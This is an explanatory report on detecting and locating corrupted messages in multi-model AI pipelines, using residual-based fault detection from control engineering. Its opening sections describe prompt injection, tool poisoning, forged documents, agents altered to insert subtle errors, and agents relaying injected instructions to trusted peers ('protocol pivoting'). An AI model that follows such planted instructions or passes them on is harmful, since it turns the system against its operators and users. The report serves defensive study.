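# Detecting and locating corrupted messages between components of multi-model AI systems

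## How do messages between AI components become corrupted?

A multi-model AI system is a group of AI models and ordinary programs that each do part of a task and pass their results to one another. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, so most of the messages are text. Developers call an LLM an agent when it can work towards a goal over several steps, use outside programs ("tools") and keep a memory of what it has done. Each model works on whatever it receives, so if one message is wrong, later models may build on it. The error can then reach the final output in fluent prose that doesn't show where it began.

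Engineers of aircraft, power grids and chemical plants have faced a similar problem for decades, since a wrong sensor reading misleads every controller that depends on it. They usually compare what a component reports with what a model of the system predicts, and treat the difference, called the residual, as a possible sign of a fault. It is still an open question how well this method works for messages written as sentences, and the answer depends first on how those messages become corrupted.

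### An example pipeline

Suppose a company builds a system of four components to answer questions about its contracts. A retriever searches the company's documents and returns the relevant passages. An analyst model reads the passages and draws a conclusion. A second model, the checker, compares the conclusion with the passages, and a writer turns the approved conclusion into a short report. An employee asks how much notice the company must give before ending a supply contract. The contract requires ninety days.

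```
documents --> RETRIEVER --> ANALYST --> CHECKER --> WRITER --> report
                  |                        ^
                  +------------------------+
```

This is a directed graph. Its nodes are the components, V = {R, A, C, W}, and its edges are the channels that carry messages, E = {R→A, R→C, A→C, C→W}. A component's neighbours are the components that send messages directly to it, so the checker has two neighbours and the writer has one. Corruption spreads only in the direction of the edges, so a wrong message from the analyst can mislead the checker and the writer, but not the retriever. The checker can compare the analyst's conclusion with the passages because it receives them directly from the retriever. The writer has no other messages to compare with the checker's, so whatever the checker sends goes into the report.

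Two open standards carry much of the traffic in working systems. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) describes them as separate layers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Under A2A, each agent keeps its memory and internal state private and shares only the context that the recipient needs. This design is sensible, but it means that the recipient has to judge a message without seeing the work behind it. A single request may also cross both layers, when an agent that receives a task over A2A calls its tools over MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees both standards, reports that Arushi Garg of Adobe and MV Shiva of Google have warned of a blind spot at this boundary.

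### Three places where corruption enters

A message is corrupted if a fault or an attack has made its content wrong or harmful. A fault is an unintended departure from correct behaviour, while an attack is one that an adversary causes deliberately and may design to avoid detection. Suppose the employee's report gives the notice period as thirty days. A fault or an attack could have produced that figure at any of three places.

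A message can become corrupted through the inputs, memory or tools that a component works from. A clerk may have left an outdated contract in the document store, or an adversary may have planted a forged one. In either case, the retriever works correctly but returns a false passage. When the component is an LLM, the planted text can also be an instruction. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it has to read in the same stream of text, and it sometimes follows an instruction that it finds in the material. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

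The component that writes a message can also corrupt it, as when the analyst reads "ninety" and writes "thirty". Language models make such errors on their own, but an adversary who can edit the analyst's standing instructions or replace its model can cause the same error deliberately.

Finally, a message can change in the channel between two components. The analyst writes "ninety", but a software error garbles the text or an intruder rewrites it before it reaches the checker. An intruder might also invent a whole message and send it under the analyst's name.

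The checker's second route helps in only some of these cases. If the analyst misreads the contract, or someone alters the analyst's message to the checker, the conclusion no longer matches the passages the checker holds, and a competent checker can notice. If the contract in the store is forged, both routes deliver the same false figure, so the checker finds no mismatch. The checker also can't detect a change to its message to the writer, because that change happens after the check.

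The security literature covers all three places, though unevenly. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They describe memory poisoning within an agent and message injection and impersonation between agents, and warn that the effects may stay invisible until many steps later. About 66% of the papers concern what the review calls the perception layer, where a model takes in its input, which includes prompt injection. Work on attacks outnumbers work on defences by 3.9 to 1, so researchers know much more about how to corrupt an agent's messages than about how to detect the corruption.

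### What a signature can and cannot show

Cryptographic signatures are a good way to detect corruption in the channel. The analyst's software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the checker's software holds a matching public key. The analyst's software computes a short digest of the message text, uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature, and sends the signature with the message. The checker's software uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the text that arrived. The test fails if someone changed "ninety" to "thirty" on the way, or if an impostor without the private key sent the message. An intruder can still resend an old message with its valid signature, so the signed text needs a serial number or a time. The test also can't detect a message that never arrives, because there is no signature to check.

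The test shows who sent the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the text is true. If the analyst misread the contract, its software signs "thirty days" with the genuine key and the test succeeds. If the contract was a forgery, the retriever's software signs the false passage too. The same limit applies to A2A, which since version 0.3 has allowed developers to sign an Agent Card, the file that lists what an agent can do and where to reach it. A valid card helps to establish which agent is on the other end, but it does not guarantee that what the agent sends will be true.

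A company could also require signatures from everyone who supplies documents or tools. This would expose tampering after publication, but a dishonest supplier could still validly sign a tool that was malicious from its first release, and such suppliers seem to be common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports an analysis by the security vendor Ox Security of 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) that Ox Security flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means harmful instructions hidden in a tool. Ox Security also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare with. These figures are Ox Security's own count, and it sells protection against this threat.

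### The vocabulary of detection

To catch corruption that signatures miss, a system has to examine the content of its messages. Detection means deciding that something in the system is wrong, while isolation, in the engineering sense, means deciding which component or channel is the source. In the contract pipeline, raising an alarm over the figure "thirty days" is detection, and working out that the analyst produced it, rather than the retriever or a channel, is isolation. Isolation is usually harder because several components have repeated the error by the time the report looks wrong.

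Most detectors score each message by how unusual or inconsistent it looks, and flag messages that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of corrupted messages that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. When corruption is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are corrupted, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 90 of the corrupted messages and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

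Many detectors first turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers they can calculate with. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. For example, "the notice period is ninety days" should lie near "the company must give three months' warning", although they share hardly any words. But it may lie even nearer to "the notice period is thirty days", which has a different meaning.

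### How much harm one faulty agent does

The damage from a single bad component depends partly on how the components are connected. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by making agents faulty in two ways. AutoTransform corrupts the agent itself by rewriting its profile, the text that defines its role, so that it keeps working as before but adds inconspicuous errors to its output. Because AutoTransform gave the experimenters no exact control over the number or type of errors, they also built AutoInject, which intercepts an agent's messages and inserts errors directly, much as an intruder on the channel would. In a deployed system, signatures would expose changes like those AutoInject makes, but not errors produced by an agent that AutoTransform had altered.

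Huang and colleagues applied both methods to six existing multi-agent systems on four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, translating, and judging the quality of texts. They grouped the systems by structure, with two systems for each of three structures.

| Structure | Flow of messages | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A→B→C | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration |
| Flat | A↔B↔C | Camel, SPP |
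| Hierarchical | A→(B↔C) | MAD, AgentVerse |

In a hierarchical system, one agent directs others that also talk among themselves. Performance dropped least in this structure, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two. The ranking is plausible, but it rests on only two systems per structure. The two hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, differ from the other four in more than which agents send messages to which, and any of those other differences could explain part of the gap. All six systems come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

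In the same experiments, errors of meaning lowered performance more than syntax errors did. This makes detection harder, because syntax errors are the kind a program can often find mechanically. Adding more errors to a single message did further harm only up to a point. Tasks with strict standards of correctness suffered most. In some cases the added errors improved the result, because a conspicuous new mistake prompted agents to recheck work that already contained an old one.

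The 2024 preprint of *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also reports that faults were more serious in agents that give instructions than in agents that carry them out. In Camel, for example, the assistant agent had trouble recognising harmful instructions from the agent above it because its role was simply to follow them. More rounds of conversation did not reliably make a system more resilient, but explicit scrutiny helped. A "Challenger" changes the agents' profiles so that they question one another's results, and an "Inspector" is an additional agent that reviews and corrects every message. At best, these methods recovered 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made, but those agents were not trying to get past an inspector, as an attacker who knows the detector would.

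### Instructions relayed between trusted agents

The tendency to follow orders from inside the system also appears outside experiments. In October 2026 news sites reported the findings of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher who spent some months examining systems that connect agents to one another and to tools. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP") that he had demonstrated attacks on systems with links to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, a French government digital service and the US federal government.

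In general, the weakness arises when an agent comes across a harmful instruction in some content or during a task and passes it on as ordinary work. The next agent accepts the request because it comes from another agent in the system, although it might have refused the same request from an outside source. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one system of communication and then exploits the trust built into another. Infobae, an Argentine news site, explains that the attacks are hard to notice because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

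Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards the technique as essentially a form of prompt injection. This seems right about how the instruction enters the system, and it places the attack among the corruptions of a component's input. Mohiuddin's term draws attention to what happens next, which also matters to a defender. A filter on incoming content has one chance to catch the instruction in its original context. After that, the instruction is an internal message with a correct address and, if the system uses signatures, a valid signature.

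The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases received a severity score of 8 out of 10, and a flaw in a Rapid7 tool received 2.7. The public record of the Google flaw, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) reproduces, dates from 31 July 2026 and credits Mohiuddin as the finder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as high. Both entries describe a weakness in one tool, which an attacker could cause to contact forbidden network addresses. The score of 8 therefore measures what could happen at the end of the chain, not how readily agents relay harmful instructions. Google's repair restricts the addresses that the tool may contact, but the agents upstream can still pass a harmful instruction along. Both news sites recommend that developers apply "zero trust" and check every instruction that reaches a tool as though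 it came from a potentially hostile outsider, even when the sender is another agent in the same company.

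## How does a residual reveal a fault and show where it is?

A sensor reading, like a message with a valid signature, can be genuine and still wrong. The simplest way to check it is to compare readings from several sensors of the same kind. AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a lecture series for NATO's aerospace engineers, lists the drawbacks of duplicate equipment on aircraft: cost, weight and extra wiring that picks up stray signals. The lectures present an alternative called analytical redundancy, which replaces some of the duplicate hardware with calculation. The laws of physics connect the quantities that different sensors measure, so engineers can use some readings to predict others.

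Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021), in *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, give the example of an electrical resistor. If the nominal resistance is Rₙ, and meters measure the voltage V and the current I, then

```
r = Rₙ − V/I
```

should be close to zero. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms, the voltage is 10 volts and the current is 0.1 amperes. The residual is zero. If a partial short circuit halves the resistance, the current doubles and the residual rises to 50. But the residual also rises to 50 if the resistor is healthy and a faulty voltmeter reads 5 volts instead of 10. So this one residual can detect either fault, but can't distinguish between them. It can also give a false alarm, because a resistor's true resistance changes with temperature while Rₙ stays fixed.

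Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* divides failure detection into two stages, generating residuals and making decisions from them. The first stage needs an equation that relates the readings to each other. Sensor readings usually have such an equation, but text messages do not.

### Residuals from an observer

Most systems change over time, so their model has to describe how one moment leads to the next. The standard linear form is

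```
x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)
y(k)   = C x(k) + v(k)
```

where k counts time steps. The state x lists the quantities that determine what the system does next, such as the water levels in a set of tanks. The inputs u are the controller's commands, and y is the list of sensor readings. A, B and C are matrices of known numbers. The other two terms are random: w represents disturbances to the system, and v represents noise in the sensors.

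Engineers rarely know x exactly, so they estimate it with an observer, which is a program that runs the same model alongside the real system. If x̂ is the estimate, the observer computes

```
r(k)    = y(k) − C x̂(k)
x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)
```

At each step, the observer predicts the sensor readings as Cx̂(k) and subtracts them from the actual readings to get the residual. It then advances its estimate to the next step and corrects it using the residual. The matrix L, called the gain, sets the size of this correction. Without the correction, the estimate would recover from a disturbance only as fast as the system itself settled, and in an unstable system the estimate would drift away from the true state. The Kalman filter is an observer whose gain gives the smallest average squared error when the noise behaves as the model assumes.

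To see why the residual works as a warning, let e = x − x̂ be the error in the estimate, and suppose that a fault adds an amount δ to the sensor readings. Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's gives

```
e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + w(k) − L v(k) − L δ(k)
r(k)   = C e(k) + v(k) + δ(k)
```

The inputs u have cancelled, so the controller's commands don't affect the residual. If the sensors are healthy, δ is zero and only noise remains. This noise averages to zero if the engineers have chosen L so that old errors die away. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, adds that the residuals of a Kalman filter with a correct model are "white", meaning that earlier values don't help predict the next one. A residual that stays away from zero or follows a pattern is therefore a sign that the system no longer matches its model.

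The sensor error δ appears in both equations, which causes a problem that a water tank can illustrate. Every minute, the tank loses a tenth of its water and a pump adds 10 litres, so x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k). The level settles at 100 litres. A sensor reports the level, and the observer has a gain of 0.4. The table shows the residual, without noise, after each of two faults that begin at minute 0.

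| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 10 litres too high | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Tank leaks 5 litres a minute | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −8.75 | −9.4 | −10 |

The sensor is still just as wrong in the fourth minute, but the residual has shrunk by three-quarters. Each correction has moved the estimate towards the false reading, so the prediction and the reading have moved closer together. The leak produces the opposite pattern, because the observer's model doesn't include a leak and keeps predicting too much water. A lower gain would keep the sensor fault visible for longer. With a gain of zero, the residual would stay at 10, but the error from an ordinary disturbance would shrink by only a tenth each minute.

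### Parity relations

Engineers can also produce a residual without estimating the state. In the tank example, the level reading at one minute should follow from the reading and the pump input a minute earlier:

```
r(k) = y(k) − 0.9 y(k−1) − u(k−1)
```

This is a parity relation, a combination of recent readings and inputs that equals zero when the system has no fault. The faulty sensor gives a residual of 10 in the first minute and 1 in every minute after that, while the leak gives −5 every minute.

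Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, show how to find such relations for any linear model. Take the readings from a window of p + 1 steps and subtract the part that the inputs explain. If there is no noise, what remains is the state at the start of the window multiplied by the stacked matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAᵖ. Now look for a row of weights g that satisfies

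```
g · [C; CA; … ; CAᵖ] = 0
```

Applying these weights to the readings cancels the unknown state, whatever its value, and leaves zero. For the tank with p = 1, the stacked matrix is [1; 0.9] and the weights are (−0.9, 1), which gives the relation above. Engineers can also rearrange the relation to put one sensor's current reading on the left. The right-hand side is then what Chow and colleagues call a "synthetic measurement", which acts as a duplicate sensor.

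The synthetic measurement is only as accurate as the model. Suppose the tank really loses 8% of its water each minute, not the 10% in the model. At a level of 100 litres, the residual is 2 even though nothing is broken, which is twice the lasting effect of the faulty sensor. To reduce this problem, Chow and colleagues list several plausible versions of the model and find the weights that bring the residual closest to zero across all of them. Their method ranks the relations from most to least robust, so engineers can rely on the best ones. They also advise against always discarding the less robust relations, because one that is sensitive to model error may also be extremely sensitive to an important fault.

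The choice between an observer and a parity relation matters less than it may seem. In *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, Nyberg and Nielsen extended the parity method so that it can produce every possible residual generator for a linear system. The main difference is that a parity relation uses a fixed window of readings, while an observer's estimate depends on all earlier readings.

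### Deciding when a residual is too large

Noise keeps a healthy residual from being exactly zero, so the system needs a rule for raising an alarm. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare two rules. Both begin by turning the residuals from m sensors into a single number:

```
z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k)
```

Σ is the covariance matrix of the healthy residuals, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. With one residual, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so a residual of three standard deviations gives z = 9. Dividing by Σ keeps a naturally noisy sensor from dominating the result. When the system is healthy and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m.

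The chi-squared test looks at one time step and raises an alarm if

```
z(k) > α
```

Because the distribution is known, engineers can choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold α from it. For a single residual, α = 9 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, or one false alarm in about 370 readings. At that rate, a sensor read twenty times a second would produce more than three false alarms a minute.

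The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

```
S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)
```

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, and then resets S to zero. It subtracts a constant allowance, b, at every step. Murguia and Ruths show that b should be larger than m, since otherwise ordinary noise can push S up until it causes an alarm, however high τ is. Engineers therefore choose b first and then set τ to give the false-alarm rate they want. No exact formula connects τ to that rate, so Murguia and Ruths approximate the rate by dividing the possible values of S into small intervals and calculating the chance that S moves from each interval to the others.

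The CUSUM test catches small, persistent faults sooner than the chi-squared test. If a lasting fault shifts a single residual by one standard deviation, the chi-squared test with α = 9 has about a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm at each reading, so it takes 44 readings on average to detect the fault. The same fault doubles the average value of z from 1 to 2. With b = 1.5, before the fault the CUSUM test's running total falls by an average of 0.5 per reading when it is above zero, and after the fault it rises by an average of 0.5. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM test with the same false-alarm rate needs about half as many readings as the chi-squared test.

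The chi-squared test is better than the CUSUM test at detecting large, sudden faults, especially brief ones. It detects a shift of four standard deviations on the first reading about 84% of the time. The CUSUM test needs a higher threshold to keep runs of ordinary noise from raising its total enough to cause an alarm, so it more often needs another reading to detect the fault. If the fault has ended by then, the total may fall back to zero without an alarm.

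The CUSUM test can also miss a persistent fault. In the tank example, if healthy noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 3, the faulty level sensor shifts the residual by 3.3 standard deviations at first, but eventually by only two-thirds of one. The average value of z is then about 1.44, which is less than an allowance of 1.5, so the total tends to fall even though the sensor is still wrong by 10 litres. A smaller allowance would detect this fault but also make the test more sensitive to small errors in the model.

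### Finding the faulty component

An alarm from one residual shows that something is wrong among the components that residual depends on. To narrow this down, engineers build several residuals that depend on different components and record in a table which residuals should react to a fault in each component. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2018) calls this table a binary structure matrix. If each row represents a component, the row is that component's fault signature.

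Suppose three estimators, a, b and c, estimate the same quantity, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The residuals are the three pairwise differences between their estimates. In the table, 1 means the residual should exceed its threshold.

| Faulty estimator | a−b | b−c | a−c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A fault is detectable if its row contains at least one 1. Two faults are isolable, in the ideal case, if their rows differ. All three rows here meet both conditions, so we should be able to use the table to identify any single faulty estimator.

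The difference between two independent estimators has a standard deviation of √2, so a threshold of 3√2, or about 4.24, corresponds to three standard deviations. If an error of 10 enters a, the residuals a−b and a−c are close to 10, while b−c stays close to zero. The pattern is therefore (1,0,1), which matches the row for a.

An error has to be well above the threshold for this to work reliably. If the error in a is 5, each of the two affected residuals has about a 70% chance of exceeding 4.24, but both exceed it only about 56% of the time. In more than a quarter of cases only one does, which gives a pattern such as (1,0,0) that matches no row, so the system detects the fault but does not isolate it.

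The table gives a worse result if the same error of 10 enters both a and b. The residual a−b stays close to zero, but both estimates now differ from c. This produces the pattern (0,1,1), which is the signature of a fault in c. If the system removes c, it discards the only correct estimate and keeps the two wrong ones. The residuals are accurate, and the two that involve c are far above the threshold, so neither better sensors nor a different threshold would help. The mistake comes from the assumption, built into the table, that only one estimator fails at a time.

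More estimators help only if they fail independently. With a fourth estimator, d, an error shared by a and b would split the group into two pairs, each with matching estimates, and the system could detect the disagreement but not identify the faulty pair. A fifth correct estimator would give the correct side a majority. But if all the estimators share the same error, every difference stays close to zero and the residuals show no fault.

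Estimators that measure the same thing are a simple example, but in most systems each residual combines several different sensors. Khorasgani and colleagues recommend building each residual from as few sensors as possible. A residual that uses most of the system's sensors reacts to most of its faults, so its column in the table is nearly all 1s and does little to tell those faults apart. A residual with few sensors is more likely to react to one fault and ignore another. It also contains fewer uncertain parameters that could cause a false alarm.

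Willsky describes another way to locate a fault, using a bank of Kalman filters instead of a table. One filter models the healthy system, and each of the others models a particular fault. The method compares the filters' residuals, each scaled by its expected size if that filter's model were correct, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model. These probabilities replace the pattern of 0s and 1s, but the method can recognise only faults that someone has modelled. It can also react slowly. After a long healthy period, a fault's probability may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and no later evidence can then raise it. In several applications, Willsky avoided this by setting a minimum probability of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

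### Residuals learned from data

All these methods need a good model of the system, and many machines don't have one. Engineers can instead train a neural network on data from normal operation to predict one sensor's reading from other sensors' readings, then use its predictions to calculate the residual. This requires neither exact equations nor examples of faults, which are scarce in reliable machines.

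Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tested whether such residuals can still locate a fault. He simulated two connected water tanks, with sensors for the level in each tank and the outflow from each. He assumed that engineers would know which quantities affect which others, such as that a tank's outflow depends on its level, but not the formulas. From this structure he chose seven sets of relations that each contained enough redundancy for a residual, and trained neural networks to fill in the unknown functions, using only fault-free data. Because each network used only the variables in its own set, Jung knew in advance which faults each residual should react to. These are the signatures of four of the eight possible fault locations:

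| Location of fault | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water balance of tank one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outflow sensor of tank one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outflow pipe of tank two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Level sensor of tank two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Jung first simulated a leak in tank one, which changes its water balance. Residuals r5 and r6 clearly left their normal range, but r7, which should also have reacted, did not. Jung suggests that the network behind r7 may not have been accurate enough to show the leak. Because the pattern matches no row of the table exactly, he used a looser rule that keeps every location that could affect all the residuals that reacted and ignores the residuals that did not. This left two candidates, tank one's water balance, which was the correct answer, and its outflow sensor.

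He then simulated a blockage in the outflow pipe of tank two. Residuals r1 and r4 changed clearly, and r7 changed slightly. Residual r3 jumped when the blockage began but returned to normal while the pipe was still blocked. This is probably because r3 compares the outflow from tank two with a prediction based on the inflow from tank one, and the outflow recovers. The blockage reduces the outflow at first, but the water in tank two then rises until the extra pressure pushes water out as fast as it enters. Residual r1 probably stayed abnormal because it compares the outflow with the level in the same tank, which is now too high for that outflow.

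The return of r3 to normal matters because it is the only residual that distinguishes the blocked pipe from a faulty level sensor in tank two. Jung's rule, applied to r1 and r4, left both faults as candidates. He notes that if a change detector had also raised an alarm on r3 when it jumped, the pipe would have been the only candidate. An engineer who looked only at the later residuals, counted the small change in r7 and searched for an exact match would have found the row for the level sensor, and might have replaced a working sensor. A system that isolates faults from signatures therefore needs to record which residuals reacted, even briefly, as well as which are abnormal now.

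Jung showed that learned residuals can narrow down the location of a fault absent from the training data. But he tested only two simulated faults, and he judged which residuals had changed by comparing their distributions before and after each fault. The 2025 LiU-ICE competition provided a harder test because it used a real engine. Competitors had to diagnose faults in the air path of an internal combustion engine, using an incomplete model and measurements from a test bed. The faults were a leak in the intake manifold and errors in three sensors, which measured air flow, intercooler pressure and intake manifold pressure. The organisers created the sensor errors by multiplying the readings by a constant between 0.8 and 1.15.

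The winning entry, which Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, used separate methods for detection and isolation. For detection, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A network trained only on healthy data should reconstruct unfamiliar data badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a residual. To avoid alarms from momentary noise, they added a filter that declared a fault for the rest of the drive once the autoencoder had flagged 80% of the readings from the last seven seconds.

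To isolate faults, Coursey and colleagues used the known structure of the engine, much as Jung had used the structure of the tanks. They trained four small networks, each to predict one quantity from others. In theory, the four residuals gave each fault a different signature, but the data were so noisy and limited that the signature table could not isolate all the faults consistently, even after they adjusted the thresholds. They replaced the table with another neural network, which took the sizes of the four residuals and estimated the probability of each fault. This classifier uses more of the information in the residuals than a pattern of 0s and 1s does, but it needs labelled examples of the faults, and not needing them was one of the method's main advantages.

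On the organisers' data, the entry flagged 87% of the faulty time with no false alarms. The seven-second filter contributed to both results by suppressing false alarms and delaying true ones. For a leak through a 4-millimetre opening, the alarm came only in the last 14% of the faulty period. The isolation network gave the correct fault an average probability of 73.8%, which is not the share of cases in which it named the correct fault. The figure also overstates how well the network would do on new drives, because Coursey and colleagues had trained the classifier on those same faulty drives.

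The organisers then tested the entry on data from city driving, which was new to it. The detection rate rose to 100%, but the false alarm rate averaged 52.6% and reached 91.3% on healthy drives. A detector that raises an alarm nearly all the time will detect nearly every fault, so the 100% rate is weak evidence that the entry could tell faults from healthy driving. The autoencoder had learned what was normal from only two healthy drives, and it reconstructed healthy city driving as badly as faults. The filter probably made this worse, since a few seconds of unfamiliar driving could set off an alarm that lasted until the end of the drive. The entry still won, with a score of 71.2% against 60.5% for the runner-up, because the score was the average of the detection rate, the isolation probability and the share of healthy time without a false alarm.

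Isolation worsened less than detection in city driving. The correct fault received an average probability of 66.2%, compared with 77.6% for the same types of fault in the supplied data. Isolation may have worsened less because its networks learned how particular engine quantities depend on one another, and those relationships change less between city and other driving than the overall pattern of readings that the autoencoder learned. The probability varied widely between sensors, averaging 89.4% for faults in the intercooler pressure sensor but only 49.5% for faults in the manifold pressure sensor.

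## Can a subsystem catch false data from its neighbours?

In the LiU-ICE competition, one diagnostic program received every measurement from the engine. Power grids, water networks and teams of robots are often too large for this, so each subsystem has its own controller, which receives information about the rest of the system through messages from its neighbours. A false message can then mislead a controller even when all its own sensors work. But if the neighbour physically affects the subsystem, the controller can check the message against its own measurements.

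### Testing a report against local measurements

Suppose the water tank from the earlier example, now called tank one, drains into a second tank. Each minute, a tenth of the water in tank one flows into tank two, and tank two loses a tenth of its own water:

```
x₂(k+1) = 0.9 x₂(k) + 0.1 x₁(k)
```

If tank one holds 100 litres, tank two also settles at 100. The monitor at tank two measures x₂ but has no sensor for x₁, so it relies on a message m(k) in which tank one reports its level. It runs an observer with a gain of 0.4 and uses the message in place of x₁:

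```
r(k)     = y₂(k) − x̂₂(k)
x̂₂(k+1) = 0.9 x̂₂(k) + 0.1 m(k) + 0.4 r(k)
```

If the message is φ litres too high, the observer predicts 0.1φ litres too much inflow every minute. Without noise, the error in its estimate, e = x₂ − x̂₂, follows

```
e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) − 0.1 φ
```

and settles at −0.2φ, as does the residual. A report that is 50 litres too high therefore produces a residual of −10, while one that is 10 litres too high produces only −2, which would be hard to notice if noise gave the residual a standard deviation of 3. The evidence also depends on how strongly the tanks affect each other. If only a hundredth of tank one's water flowed into tank two each minute, the 50-litre error would produce a residual of −1.

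*A distributed attack detection method for multi-agent systems governed by consensus-based control* (Boem, Gallo and colleagues, 2018) presents a residual test for networks in which each controller repeatedly adjusts its own value towards the values its neighbours report. Each monitor needs a model of only its own subsystem and raises an alarm when any component of its residual exceeds a threshold. In simulation, the test caught an attacker who suddenly added a constant to the values on one link, but it missed an attack designed to be stealthy. Boem and colleagues left finding the attacked link to future work.

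Finding the link is harder because a subsystem with several neighbours adds up their effects in one prediction, so a false report from any of them could explain the mismatch. To isolate the link, the monitor needs a residual that depends on only one neighbour's messages. Gallo, Turan and colleagues (2018) built such residuals for DC microgrids (small direct-current power networks with several generating units) by giving each monitor some knowledge of its neighbours' dynamics. Some earlier methods need much more knowledge than this. According to *False Data Injection Attacks and the Distributed Countermeasure in DC Microgrids* (2020), one earlier scheme for isolating attacks required every agent to know something about the network as a whole.

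*A Distributed Cyber-Attack Detection Scheme With Application to DC Microgrids* (Gallo, Turan and colleagues, 2020) later combined the two kinds of residual. Each monitor has a local observer like the one at tank two, and an "unknown-input observer" for each neighbour. The unknown-input observer checks whether the neighbour's successive reports are consistent with that neighbour's own dynamics, cancelling the effect of inputs the monitor doesn't receive, such as the neighbour's control commands. If its residual exceeds the threshold, the monitor can identify the attacked link. If only the local observer's residual does, the monitor can detect the attack but not locate it.

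A monitor that cancels the effect of a neighbour's unknown inputs can also cancel the evidence of false data. Suppose tank one reports 100 litres, then 140, then 130. The monitor at tank two doesn't know what tank one's pump is doing, and some sequence of pump commands would explain these levels, or any others that don't fall too fast. Gallo and colleagues prove that when a neighbour has as many independent unknown inputs as independent measurements, the residual doesn't depend on the attack. DC microgrids have this problem. As a remedy, each unit simulates an artificial state, whose equations its neighbours know, and sends it along with the real measurements.

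They set the thresholds by assuming that noise and disturbances never exceed known limits. Each threshold is then at least as large as any residual that healthy operation can produce, so there are no false alarms while those limits hold. An attack is certain to cause an alarm if it contributes more than twice the threshold to the residual, because noise can cancel at most an amount equal to the threshold. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 9 litres at tank two would guarantee detection only of reports wrong by more than 90 litres. Smaller errors might cause an alarm, depending on the noise.

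### Checking how a neighbour behaves

In a team of robots, each member can also check whether its neighbours move as they should. In a method presented in 2012, Guo, Dimarogonas and Johansson, in *Distributed Real-time Fault Detection and Isolation For Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, made every agent a monitor of its neighbours. The residual for a neighbour j is

```
r_j = (velocity the control rule prescribes for j) − (velocity j actually has)
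```

The monitor calculates the actual velocity from two successive positions. It raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds γ₁ + γ₂‖u‖, where u is the prescribed velocity. The constant γ₁ allows for disturbances, and the second term allows more error when the agent should be moving fast.

The prescribed velocity is harder to calculate because it depends on the positions of j's other neighbours. Suppose the agents move along a line and the rule sets each agent's velocity to the sum of its neighbours' positions relative to its own. Agent j is at 4, the monitoring agent i is at 6, and j's other neighbour, l, is at 3. Agent j's velocity should be (6 − 4) + (3 − 4) = 1. If its motor has failed, it doesn't move and the residual is 1.

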